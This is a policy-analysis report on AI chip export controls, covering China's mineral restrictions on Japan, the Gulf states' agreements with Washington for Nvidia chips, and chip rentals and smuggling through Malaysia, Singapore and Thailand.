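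Two days after Japan announced controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, the Chinese foreign minister, Qin Gang, urged his Japanese counterpart not to help Washington hold back China's chip industry. In 2024, senior Chinese officials repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan imposed new limits on selling or servicing the tools, according to unnamed people cited in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024). Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing minerals it needed for cars.

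China's foreign ministry did not confirm the threats. It said only that it opposed the "artificial disruption" of supply chains, according to Dawn's *China warns Japan of retaliation over potential new chip curbs*. Washington was pressing Japan just as hard. American officials were helping Tokyo plan for a mineral shortage while keeping the foreign direct product rule in reserve.

Japan then did some of what each side wanted. Early in 2025 it proposed requiring licenses for more chip-related exports and added dozens more Chinese organizations to a list of buyers that need extra scrutiny. But it did not stop its companies from servicing machines in Chinese factories. China objected to the new rules but did not visibly single Japan out for punishment over them.

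China's severe punishment of Japan came later, over Taiwan. On November 7, 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and so justify using Japan's armed forces. China responded by reimposing a ban on Japanese seafood, warning tourists not to visit, and beginning to slow shipments of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

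China followed with a formal ban on January 6, 2026. No one may send dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the Japanese military or to any buyer whose use would strengthen it. China's list of these goods has 1,005 entries, according to Chinascope. The law firm GvW notes in *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026) that the ban also makes foreigners liable. For example, a trader in Singapore who passed Chinese gallium to a Japanese missile maker would be breaking Chinese law.

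In February China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organizations, including the aerospace units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, according to Jiji Press' *China Bans Export of Dual-Use Goods to Japanese Firms* (2026). It put another 20 on a watch list. In June it extended the ban to 20 more and added 20 to the watch list. Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who blamed Japanese "neo-militarism" and promised that normal trade would not suffer.

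The trade figures cast doubt on that promise. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reports that Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 metric tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 in the same months of 2026. Shipments of dysprosium and terbium oxide, which are used in strong magnets, have almost stopped. It is very unlikely that Japan's military had been receiving nearly all of the country's yttrium, so the ministry is probably withholding civilian licenses too.

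Toolmakers coat the inside of chip-etching machines with yttrium, so China's restrictions could slow production at a company like Tokyo Electron, even though they stem from a quarrel over Taiwan rather than from chip controls. By October Japan had reportedly asked the United States to help persuade China to ease the restrictions. China's foreign ministry answered that the restrictions were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

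Takaichi has not given way. She went to the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, said that Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed, and had no separate meeting with Xi, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). Her government has put more effort into recycling minerals and joined a G7 pledge to rely less on single suppliers of rare earths by 2030. Japanese companies have not rushed to leave China. In an October survey that Johnson and Yoshida cite, 49% planned to keep their Chinese operations as they were, up from 39% a year earlier.

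The dates of China's 2026 measures against Japan and Beijing's statements about them suggest that the reason was Taiwan, though some summaries of the chip dispute list the measures as retaliation for Japan's export controls. The measures are therefore poor evidence of what happens to a country that sides with Washington on chips, but they do show how much damage China is willing to do over an issue it cares enough about.

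### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have suffered from Chinese export licensing although Beijing had no dispute with them. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that yttrium oxide became about 45 times as expensive outside China between January and November 2025. Makers of gas turbines use yttrium in heat-resistant coatings, and the Gulf's planned AI data centers will need a lot of electricity. The shortage affected GE Vernova, an American company installing five large turbines at a Saudi power plant. The company asked the US government for help building up stocks.

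Beijing wanted nothing in particular from the Gulf governments here, so they had no decision to reverse. They responded by looking for other suppliers of minerals, often with American help. The Saudi mining company Maaden agreed to build a rare earth refinery with the US Department of Defense and the American producer MP Materials. An Abu Dhabi fund put $600 million into a minerals consortium alongside a US government lender.

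ORF Middle East thinks Beijing may have underestimated the effect of its controls on friendly countries. That seems right, though the mineral deals also came partly from Washington's efforts to win over the region, and might have happened without the controls. The Gulf states also kept doing business with China. Saudi Arabia gave mining licenses to the Chinese company Zijin, and Oman agreed to a $1.1 billion battery-materials plant with another Chinese firm.

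### Punishment that deters

When retaliation reverses a decision, it leaves public evidence, such as the Dutch order that Karremans issued and then suspended. Deterrence is harder to detect because the government does nothing. It can say it never planned to act, and its officials have little reason to write down that they were afraid.

South Korea once came close to saying officially that Chinese retaliation had changed its policy. After it agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile-defense system, China restricted group tourism and Korean businesses. Seoul kept the system, but in October 2017 its foreign minister told parliament that it was not considering more THAAD batteries, joining the American missile-defense network, or a military alliance with the United States and Japan. The retaliation may well have influenced these three positions, though Korean officials have since denied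 that the statement was a promise.

The most likely example in chip policy is the servicing of chipmaking machines in China. Japan still allows it after China's reported threats in 2024. Leonard and colleagues wrote that the Dutch were planning some limits on servicing that year, but ASML still maintains machines in China. Fear of losing minerals could explain both cases, but so could the money that Tokyo Electron and ASML earn from servicing, or the second Trump administration's weaker push for new controls. South Korea's reluctance to control its own toolmakers is also ambiguous, since a government can worry about losing Chinese customers without expecting Beijing to punish it.

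By punishing Japan over Taiwan, China may have made its threats more believable in Seoul and The Hague but less effective at deterring Tokyo. Japan has already lost most of the yttrium that Beijing could threaten to withhold, so it now has less to lose by restricting servicing.

Better evidence would be a ministry dropping a draft control soon after a Chinese warning, more private letters like Toyota's, or Japan tightening its rules once it had other sources of rare earths. A test may come when China's two suspensions run out on January 10 and January 27, 2027. If Congress passes the MATCH Act in December, the Dutch and Japanese governments will be deciding whether to restrict servicing just as Beijing decides whether to bring back the October 2025 controls.

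## What the Gulf states gave up and gained for American chips

The United Arab Emirates won access to American AI chips by removing Chinese equipment from its leading AI company, G42, letting American officials monitor G42's data centers, and promising to invest heavily in the United States. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to buy the chips without a license, but this exemption ends in April 2027. Saudi Arabia has received less, and Qatar has mostly announced plans. Washington offered the Gulf better terms because the region has money and energy, because a new American president took office, and because the UAE helped in a war with Iran. The possibility that the Gulf would buy Chinese chips instead seems to have mattered less.

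### G42 drops its Chinese partners

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The company built its early infrastructure with Huawei and other Chinese firms, and until October 2023 it could also buy American AI chips without a license. After the US began requiring licenses, it asked G42 to give up its Chinese partners in exchange for the chips.

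American officials already distrusted G42. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites press reports that US intelligence had found G42 supplying technology that improved China's missiles. The senators call the technology American, although the *Financial Times* headline they cite refers to "UAE technology".

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and moved computing work onto Microsoft's cloud. Under a binding agreement backed by the US and UAE governments, Microsoft could also audit how G42 used its technology. CEPA adds that the Biden administration approved the chip sales reluctantly and required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

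G42 also committed to giving up its Chinese investments. In July 2024 Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund. The Senate Democrats see the transfer as a way of obscuring G42's connection to China. It may have met an American demand that concerned only G42, but it left the investments with another Abu Dhabi firm.

These concessions did not immediately improve the UAE's legal position, since the AI Diffusion Rule still put it in the middle tier.

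### A campus mostly for American companies

On May 15, 2025, two days after the Trump administration said it would withdraw that rule, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the campus's area as ten square miles. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The agreement reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other cloud providers that the governments approved.

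According to the Senate Democrats, a preliminary agreement allowed for 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Five years at that rate would bring in 2.5 million chips, about as many Nvidia Blackwell processors as CEPA thinks 5 gigawatts could power. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that full capacity would require electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, so even a country rich in energy would have to build a lot of new supply.

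In return, the UAE promised to invest as much in the United States as it spends on the campus. White House adviser David Sacks said the data centers it financed there would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE has also promised $1.4 trillion of wider investment in the United States. It is hard to tell how much of this is new, because the Commerce Department values existing Emirati investment there at over $1 trillion.

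Chip exports to the UAE still required a license under the 2023 rules after the campus announcement. In October 2025 the United States approved exports only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42, which wanted to own chips and sell services that run on them, had to keep negotiating. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved sales only after pressing the UAE to act on its investment promises.

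On November 19, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a Blackwell chip that was then Nvidia's most advanced. That is about a third of what G42 had expected each year. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, half of the campus's first 200 megawatts. G42 had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

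G42 then agreed to closer supervision. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, told Congress that G42 would build a monitoring system that would let American officials check for breaches of export rules on its clusters. He called the system unprecedented. The Senate Democrats object that G42 is helping to write the standards it must meet to buy more chips.

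By July 2026 the company had received only a "first batch" of chips, of undisclosed size. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts were still expected to start operating before the end of the year.

### Iranian attacks on data centers

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again during the summer, after a ceasefire collapsed. The company's cloud services in the region had still not fully recovered in September.

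In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the $30 billion, 1-gigawatt first phase of the campus. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has itself been attacked. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the remaining 4 gigawatts would probably be split among several sites around the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

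The war has weakened the business case for building data centers in the Gulf. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took an average of about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. It then assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance costing 0.5% of the capital invested. On those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The assumptions look mild, given that Amazon's servers in the UAE were offline for months. A government can accept a lower return for strategic reasons, but Oracle or Microsoft may not want to.

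The data centers also protected the Gulf states less than some analysts had hoped. They did not deter Iran, which targeted them. The United States may still have defended the region more vigorously because of them, but there is no good way to check.

### The July 2026 rule

The war also brought the UAE better access to chips. On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the country into an export category that includes India, South Korea and much of Europe. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. TNW cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began.

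The new category does not give every Emirati buyer free access to AI chips. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists those that no longer need a license:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

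Everyone else in the UAE still has to apply. The department promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips G42 can buy. Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access and says that G42 can now buy millions of chips. But G42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless it "becomes" an American company by then or wins a new approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means.

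G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reports described by TNW and by AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. Either might secure the chips, but a sale would leave Americans owning most of the company that Abu Dhabi built to make itself an AI power. TNW argues that every concession so far has won only temporary permission. This is true for G42, but the approval for Emirati government agencies has no end date.

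Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that the UAE's new status is unusual. The country belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate controls on sensitive exports, which suggests that the upgrade had more to do with the alliance than with an ordinary assessment of Emirati export controls.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025, the same week as the campus deal. Nvidia agreed to send Humain 18,000 GB300 chips, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals*, and Humain later spoke of 600,000 chips over three years. In November, Washington authorized 35,000 chips for Humain, the same number as for G42. The day before, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had visited the White House and raised his promise of Saudi investment in the United States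 to almost $1 trillion.

Humain received some of its chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. Humain now plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centers. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, reports that Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for less than a tenth of a gigawatt, so most of the Saudi plan still has no visible financing.

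Qatar has gained less. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped its chip purchases and its neighbors', as the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* notes. Qatari companies were among the partners in the deals American firms announced in May 2025. That December, a company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund announced a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture with Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. But neither the November 2025 approvals nor the July 2026 rule covered a Qatari company.

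| Buyer | Announced | Approved | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | 100,000 chips a year | 35,000 in November 2025; no limit from July 2026 to April 2027 | A first batch, size undisclosed |
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 chips a year | Some licenses by October 2025; no license needed since July 2026 | No total published |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 600,000 chips over three years | 35,000 in November 2025 | Some, from December 2025 |
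| Qatari companies | A $20 billion infrastructure venture | Not covered by either decision | No total published |

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become a template for other Gulf states. Just Security predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will ask for similar treatment and that favoring the UAE over them will be hard to sustain. Saudi Arabia can offer money and energy, but to get similar treatment it would have to match what the UAE did in the war or give Washington some other reason to agree.

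### The Chinese ties that remain

Emirati officials told researchers that they were decoupling from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties with both China and the United States, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The UAE has kept AI fairly separate from its other economic ties with China. Its phone companies built much of their 5G networks with Huawei, and Alibaba opened a second cloud data center in Dubai in October 2025, five months after the campus deal.

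Saudi Arabia has separated American and Chinese technology less. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba runs a cloud joint venture there with the Saudi telecoms company stc. Also in 2023, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology developed an Arabic language model with a university in Shenzhen. Humain has since built a product on a Chinese model.

An earlier dispute shows that the UAE can refuse American demands about Chinese equipment. In 2021 Washington was worried about selling F-35 fighter jets to a country whose phone networks relied on Huawei. The UAE suspended the talks that December and went without the aircraft. It cited the cost and American limits on how it could use them, so Huawei may have been only part of the reason. Still, the UAE put the jets at risk by keeping Huawei in its phone networks, but later removed Huawei from G42 to get AI chips. Replacing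 a national phone network would also have been far more expensive than replacing one company's servers.

The Gulf states are also investing outside the two powers. MGX has put more money into a data center near Paris that will serve the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers. PubAffairs Bruxelles presents European firms as a way for Gulf governments to diversify. These investments do not replace Nvidia's chips, which European data centers also need.

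### Chips for China and jobs abroad

Critics of the Gulf deals worry that the chips will help China. A Chinese company would find it easier to rent the chips over the internet than to smuggle them, because a rack of Nvidia's newest processors weighs more than a ton and inspectors can count the racks in a known building. Just Security warned that the July rule made such rentals possible by exempting approved buyers from export licenses, whose conditions had restricted Chinese access to Emirati data centers.

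The Commerce Department has since closed much of this gap with its November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. The UAE's approvals do not override this part of the regulations, so G42 needs a license for chips bound for such a data center even before April. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster. Enforcement will still be difficult because it depends on what sellers know and whether customers hide who owns them.

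G42 and its American supporters answer that the company has already cut its ties to China. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, it had done so. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule inaccurate. Al Kaissi and Helberg both have an interest in the deals going ahead. The monitoring system's findings would be better evidence if American officials published them.

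The other objection is that the deals move computing power abroad. Senate Democrats said in 2025 that the deals would take scarce chips from American developers and slow construction at home. CEPA says that if American companies come to depend on Gulf energy to train their models, the Saudis and Emiratis will gain long-term leverage over those companies.

The administration replies that American companies will own and run most of the computing power, and that the UAE will pay for an equal amount in the United States. That investment will help American developers if they are short of money or electricity, but if they are short of chips, it will not replace the ones that went to Abu Dhabi. The question is mostly theoretical so far because the approved quantities have been small and deliveries slow, though the American companies that no longer need a license could change that quickly.

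### Did the Chinese option raise Washington's offer?

Fear of Chinese competition was part of the American case for selling. Sacks argued that exports would make American technology the global standard before competitors caught up. The American Security Project thinks that earlier controls had ceded influence over Gulf AI to China. If American officials believed this, the Gulf states benefited from having Huawei as a possible supplier, whether or not they mentioned it in negotiations.

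But the same fear applied to about 150 countries in the middle tier, and most of them did not get a campus. The timing also counts against a strong version of the argument. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment by 2024, and Washington's largest offers came in 2025 and 2026. If the Chinese alternative had been the UAE's main source of leverage, the offers should have got worse after G42 dropped it.

A Gulf government could threaten to buy chips from Huawei instead of American ones, but it would have ended up with a worse data center. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States could supply top chips at scale, because controls on chipmaking tools limited both the quantity and quality of Chinese chips.

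The change of president explains more. In May 2025 the Trump administration discussed letting the UAE have about ten times as many chips each year as the AI Diffusion Rule had allowed it over three years. The chips would also be more powerful. The UAE's energy supply and relationship with China had hardly changed in the four months since that rule. It had promised more investment, and the new president wanted foreign money and favored exports.

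American AI companies wanted Gulf money too. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the region's funds are discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Emirati officials also present investment as part of the relationship. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) welcomes the November approval and mentions Emirati spending on American data centers, energy and chip factories.

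Four days before Trump's inauguration, an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. MGX later used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senate Democrats list ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE and say they raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

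Helberg rejects the implication, saying the United States wanted to export the chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct. The November 2025 approvals give him some support, because Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number of chips as the UAE's G42 on the same day, even though the World Liberty stake was Emirati. The July 2026 rule is harder to judge because it favored only the UAE. The UAE's help in the war could explain that, but so could its financial ties to the president's family.

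Saudi Arabia had kept more Chinese technology in its AI sector than the UAE, yet the two countries received equal treatment in November 2025. According to Just Security, G42's reported ties to Huawei may have slowed the company's approvals. But its past with China also gave G42 something to give up in return for Microsoft's investment. The UAE may therefore have gained a little from hedging between the United States and China, but mostly by agreeing to stop doing so in AI.

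Records of the negotiations could change this assessment. Hedging would deserve more credit if Emirati officials had brought a specific Huawei offer to Washington and the Americans had allowed more chips in response, and less if the Commerce Department had set the number of chips based only on investment and available power.

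## Southeast Asian data centers, chip diversion and American trade terms

Chinese companies that cannot import the best American chips have been renting them in Southeast Asia, and until November 2026 American rules mostly allowed it. Governments in the region have taken some action against smuggling but not against the rentals. Malaysia promised in an October 2025 trade agreement to follow American export controls, but its trade minister has since said the agreement no longer applies. Malaysia still tends to tighten its rules within days of an American action, so the fear of losing chips seems to influence it more than the agreement does.

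### Renting chips in Malaysia and smuggling them to China

American and Chinese technology companies have both pledged billions of dollars to Southeast Asia. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes this to their need for land, electricity and a foothold in fast-growing digital markets. American law also helped, because Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not in the country groups that needed licenses under the 2023 rules, and for three years most buyers there could import AI chips freely.

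The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). In such a rental arrangement, the customer sends its data and instructions over the internet and gets back a trained model, while the chips stay in Johor. Shipping the same servers to China without an American license would be smuggling.

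A Chinese customer could train the same model on chips rented in a Southeast Asian data center or on chips diverted to China. Washington has more control over the rented chips, because it can order the data center to stop renting them out or deny it new hardware. It can do little about chips already in China.

Chinese companies can also have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. The Commerce Department has required a license for this since November 2023, but its withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that the department confirmed on May 31, 2026, that the requirement does apply.

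| What happens to the chips | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys them | The seller needs a license, as it has since 2023 |
| A Chinese company rents them from a Malaysian data center | The supplier needs a license if it knows that the data center provides Chinese companies with more computing power than the threshold allows |
| A trader sends them from Malaysia to China | The trader needs a license and would probably not get one |

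In January 2026 the department began considering individual applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, instead of presuming it would refuse them. But Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* notes that the change applies only to exports from the United States and requires safeguards such as independent testing there. It would not cover a trader selling H200s to China from a warehouse in Malaysia.

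Data centers that are networked to work as one count together toward the rental threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator cannot stay under it by spreading a Chinese customer across them. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Chinese companies can therefore still rent a good deal of ordinary computing power in the region, and smaller amounts for AI.

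The law firm also says the department made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier rentals were legal. If the department is right, some Malaysian operators may have been breaking American law for years without knowing it.

### Malaysia's data-center boom

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it approved 86 data-center and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). That was 35% of all investment approved in the period, according to the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, cited in Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

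By November the government had approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, nearly five times the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus. Only 55 were operating, and many of the others may never reach the size on their permits. A Shanghai-based manager who used to run a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for more electricity than they need to lock in the price, and may reserve half of it for Chinese clients.

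Chinese customers can also help finance the Southeast Asian data centers they rent. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity from several companies in the region and took some of their assets as security, a source told Reuters. One of those companies was Megaspeed, the Singaporean parent of Speedmatrix. An advance that large can help pay for servers, so a rule that drives away Chinese tenants may also reduce the money available for construction.

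Lenders reacted before the new American rule was public. Banking executives said on November 13 that they had halted about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centers, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The Shanghai-based manager thought up to half of the capacity customers have signed for across Southeast Asia "may not happen". These are rough estimates from people in the industry. A Johor property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become choosier but had not left.

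American companies can still bring chips into Malaysia and the other four newly restricted countries without a license, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. The rule is therefore likely to leave Malaysia with a smaller and more American industry than it planned.

### The July 2025 permit rule

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. The announcement came a week after reports that Washington was considering restricting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*).

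The ministry used a catch-all clause in a 2010 law that lets it control goods not on its list of sensitive items. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if it knows or has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that somebody could misuse the goods, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) reported that the ministry described the measure as a way to "close regulatory gaps" while it considered adding the chips to the list.

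The choice of clause leaves some doubt about what the rule covers. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the clause concerns goods that may help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The ministry's announcement referred to all exports of the chips, but a trader sending them to a Chinese chatbot company could argue that no such weapons are involved. Putting the chips on the list would remove that argument.

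The rule also covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so a data center in Johor needs no Malaysian permit to rent servers to a customer in China. Malaysia thus acted against smuggling, which put its access to chips at risk, but did not restrict the rentals that were bringing in investment. The United States did not generally restrict these rentals in July 2025 either, so Malaysia was not defying Washington by allowing them.

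### What Malaysia promised in its trade agreement

Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in October 2025, when Malaysia was facing high American tariffs. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US", as quoted by Hector (2025), a Malaysian blog that opposes the agreement. Article 5.2 also requires Malaysia to cooperate in keeping its citizens from doing business with companies on the Entity List.

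That is a large commitment for a country that has traditionally recognized only United Nations sanctions. Malaysia knew what it was accepting if "in force" means the controls that existed in October 2025, but the commitment could grow if the phrase means whatever controls exist at the time. The Commerce Department could then change Malaysia's obligations whenever it issued a rule, as it did in November 2026. The Dutch government is resisting the MATCH Act to avoid that kind of arrangement.

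The American government described the terms more mildly. The US trade representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions "cooperating on export controls and investment security", which could mean little more than sharing information. In *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, Yin (2025) reads the agreement more strictly, as imposing obligations on security and export controls, and warns that it leaves Malaysia less room to set its own policy.

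Another clause allowed Washington to end the agreement if Malaysia made an economic deal, for example with China, that the United States considered harmful to its interests. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) reports that critics in Malaysia called the clause a "poison pill".

The agreement's status has been unclear since early 2026. On February 20 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Malaysia its main reason to sign. In March the Malaysian trade minister said the agreement was "no longer applicable", but RANE found that neither government had ended it in writing. An American official said Malaysia had given no notice of withdrawal, according to The Diplomat's *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a formal termination since. In practice Malaysia does not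 treat Article 5.2 as binding, but Washington could still argue that it is.

The Supreme Court's ruling also partly tested what the agreement had achieved, because it removed the tariff threat. When Malaysia disowned the agreement, it kept its permit rule, which was three months older. Washington could still restrict Malaysia's access to chips, and keeping the rule suggests that this threat was enough without the tariffs. It does not show that Malaysia wanted the controls for their own sake.

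### The Singapore cases

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The law minister said that the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip.

Singapore chose the charge because it does not depend on American export law. The government says it enforces controls agreed among many countries but has no duty to enforce those the United States imposes alone. A false statement to a server company is a crime under Singapore's own law. Prosecutors therefore have to prove only that somebody lied about where the chips were going, not that the chips reached China.

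Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed for possible false declarations since the same month. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023 and American authorities began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in Singapore, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Investigations into Megaspeed and six people connected with it continue. Nobody has found that it broke the rules, and the company says its business is lawful.

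On November 23, 2026, before the investigations had finished, the United States put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. American companies now need a license to deal with them and will probably not get one, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

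American politics probably affected the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports about a personal relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the new rule on remote access as the first policy response to that scandal. Washington had known about the rentals for years, so the sudden pressure on Malaysia and Singapore was not a response to anything those governments had just done.

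Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that he did not want companies to use the country to evade American controls. Singapore had also complained that month that the United States was giving only "limited" help with its investigation, which began in early 2025, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. The complaint makes it harder to believe that Singapore was acting only to satisfy Washington. It may also have been meant to explain why the investigation had produced so few results.

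### The Bangkok company

In May 2026, American authorities publicly named a Bangkok company with a role in Thailand's national AI program. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* reports that they accused the company of helping to divert servers with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. If the allegation is true, the Thai case is several times larger than the Singaporean fraud case. It would also be more embarrassing for the government, because the company was supposed to be building Thailand's own AI capacity.

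According to Fulcrum, the region's governments lack capacity more than political will. Many Chinese companies own their foreign businesses through layers of holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands, and the ownership changes often. A regulator in Bangkok has to trace the whole chain to find out whether a data center's tenant is Chinese. Even the US government finds this hard. It listed one of Megaspeed's subsidiaries under Malaysia, and the Malaysian ministry replied that the company was Indonesian and had no data center in Malaysia.

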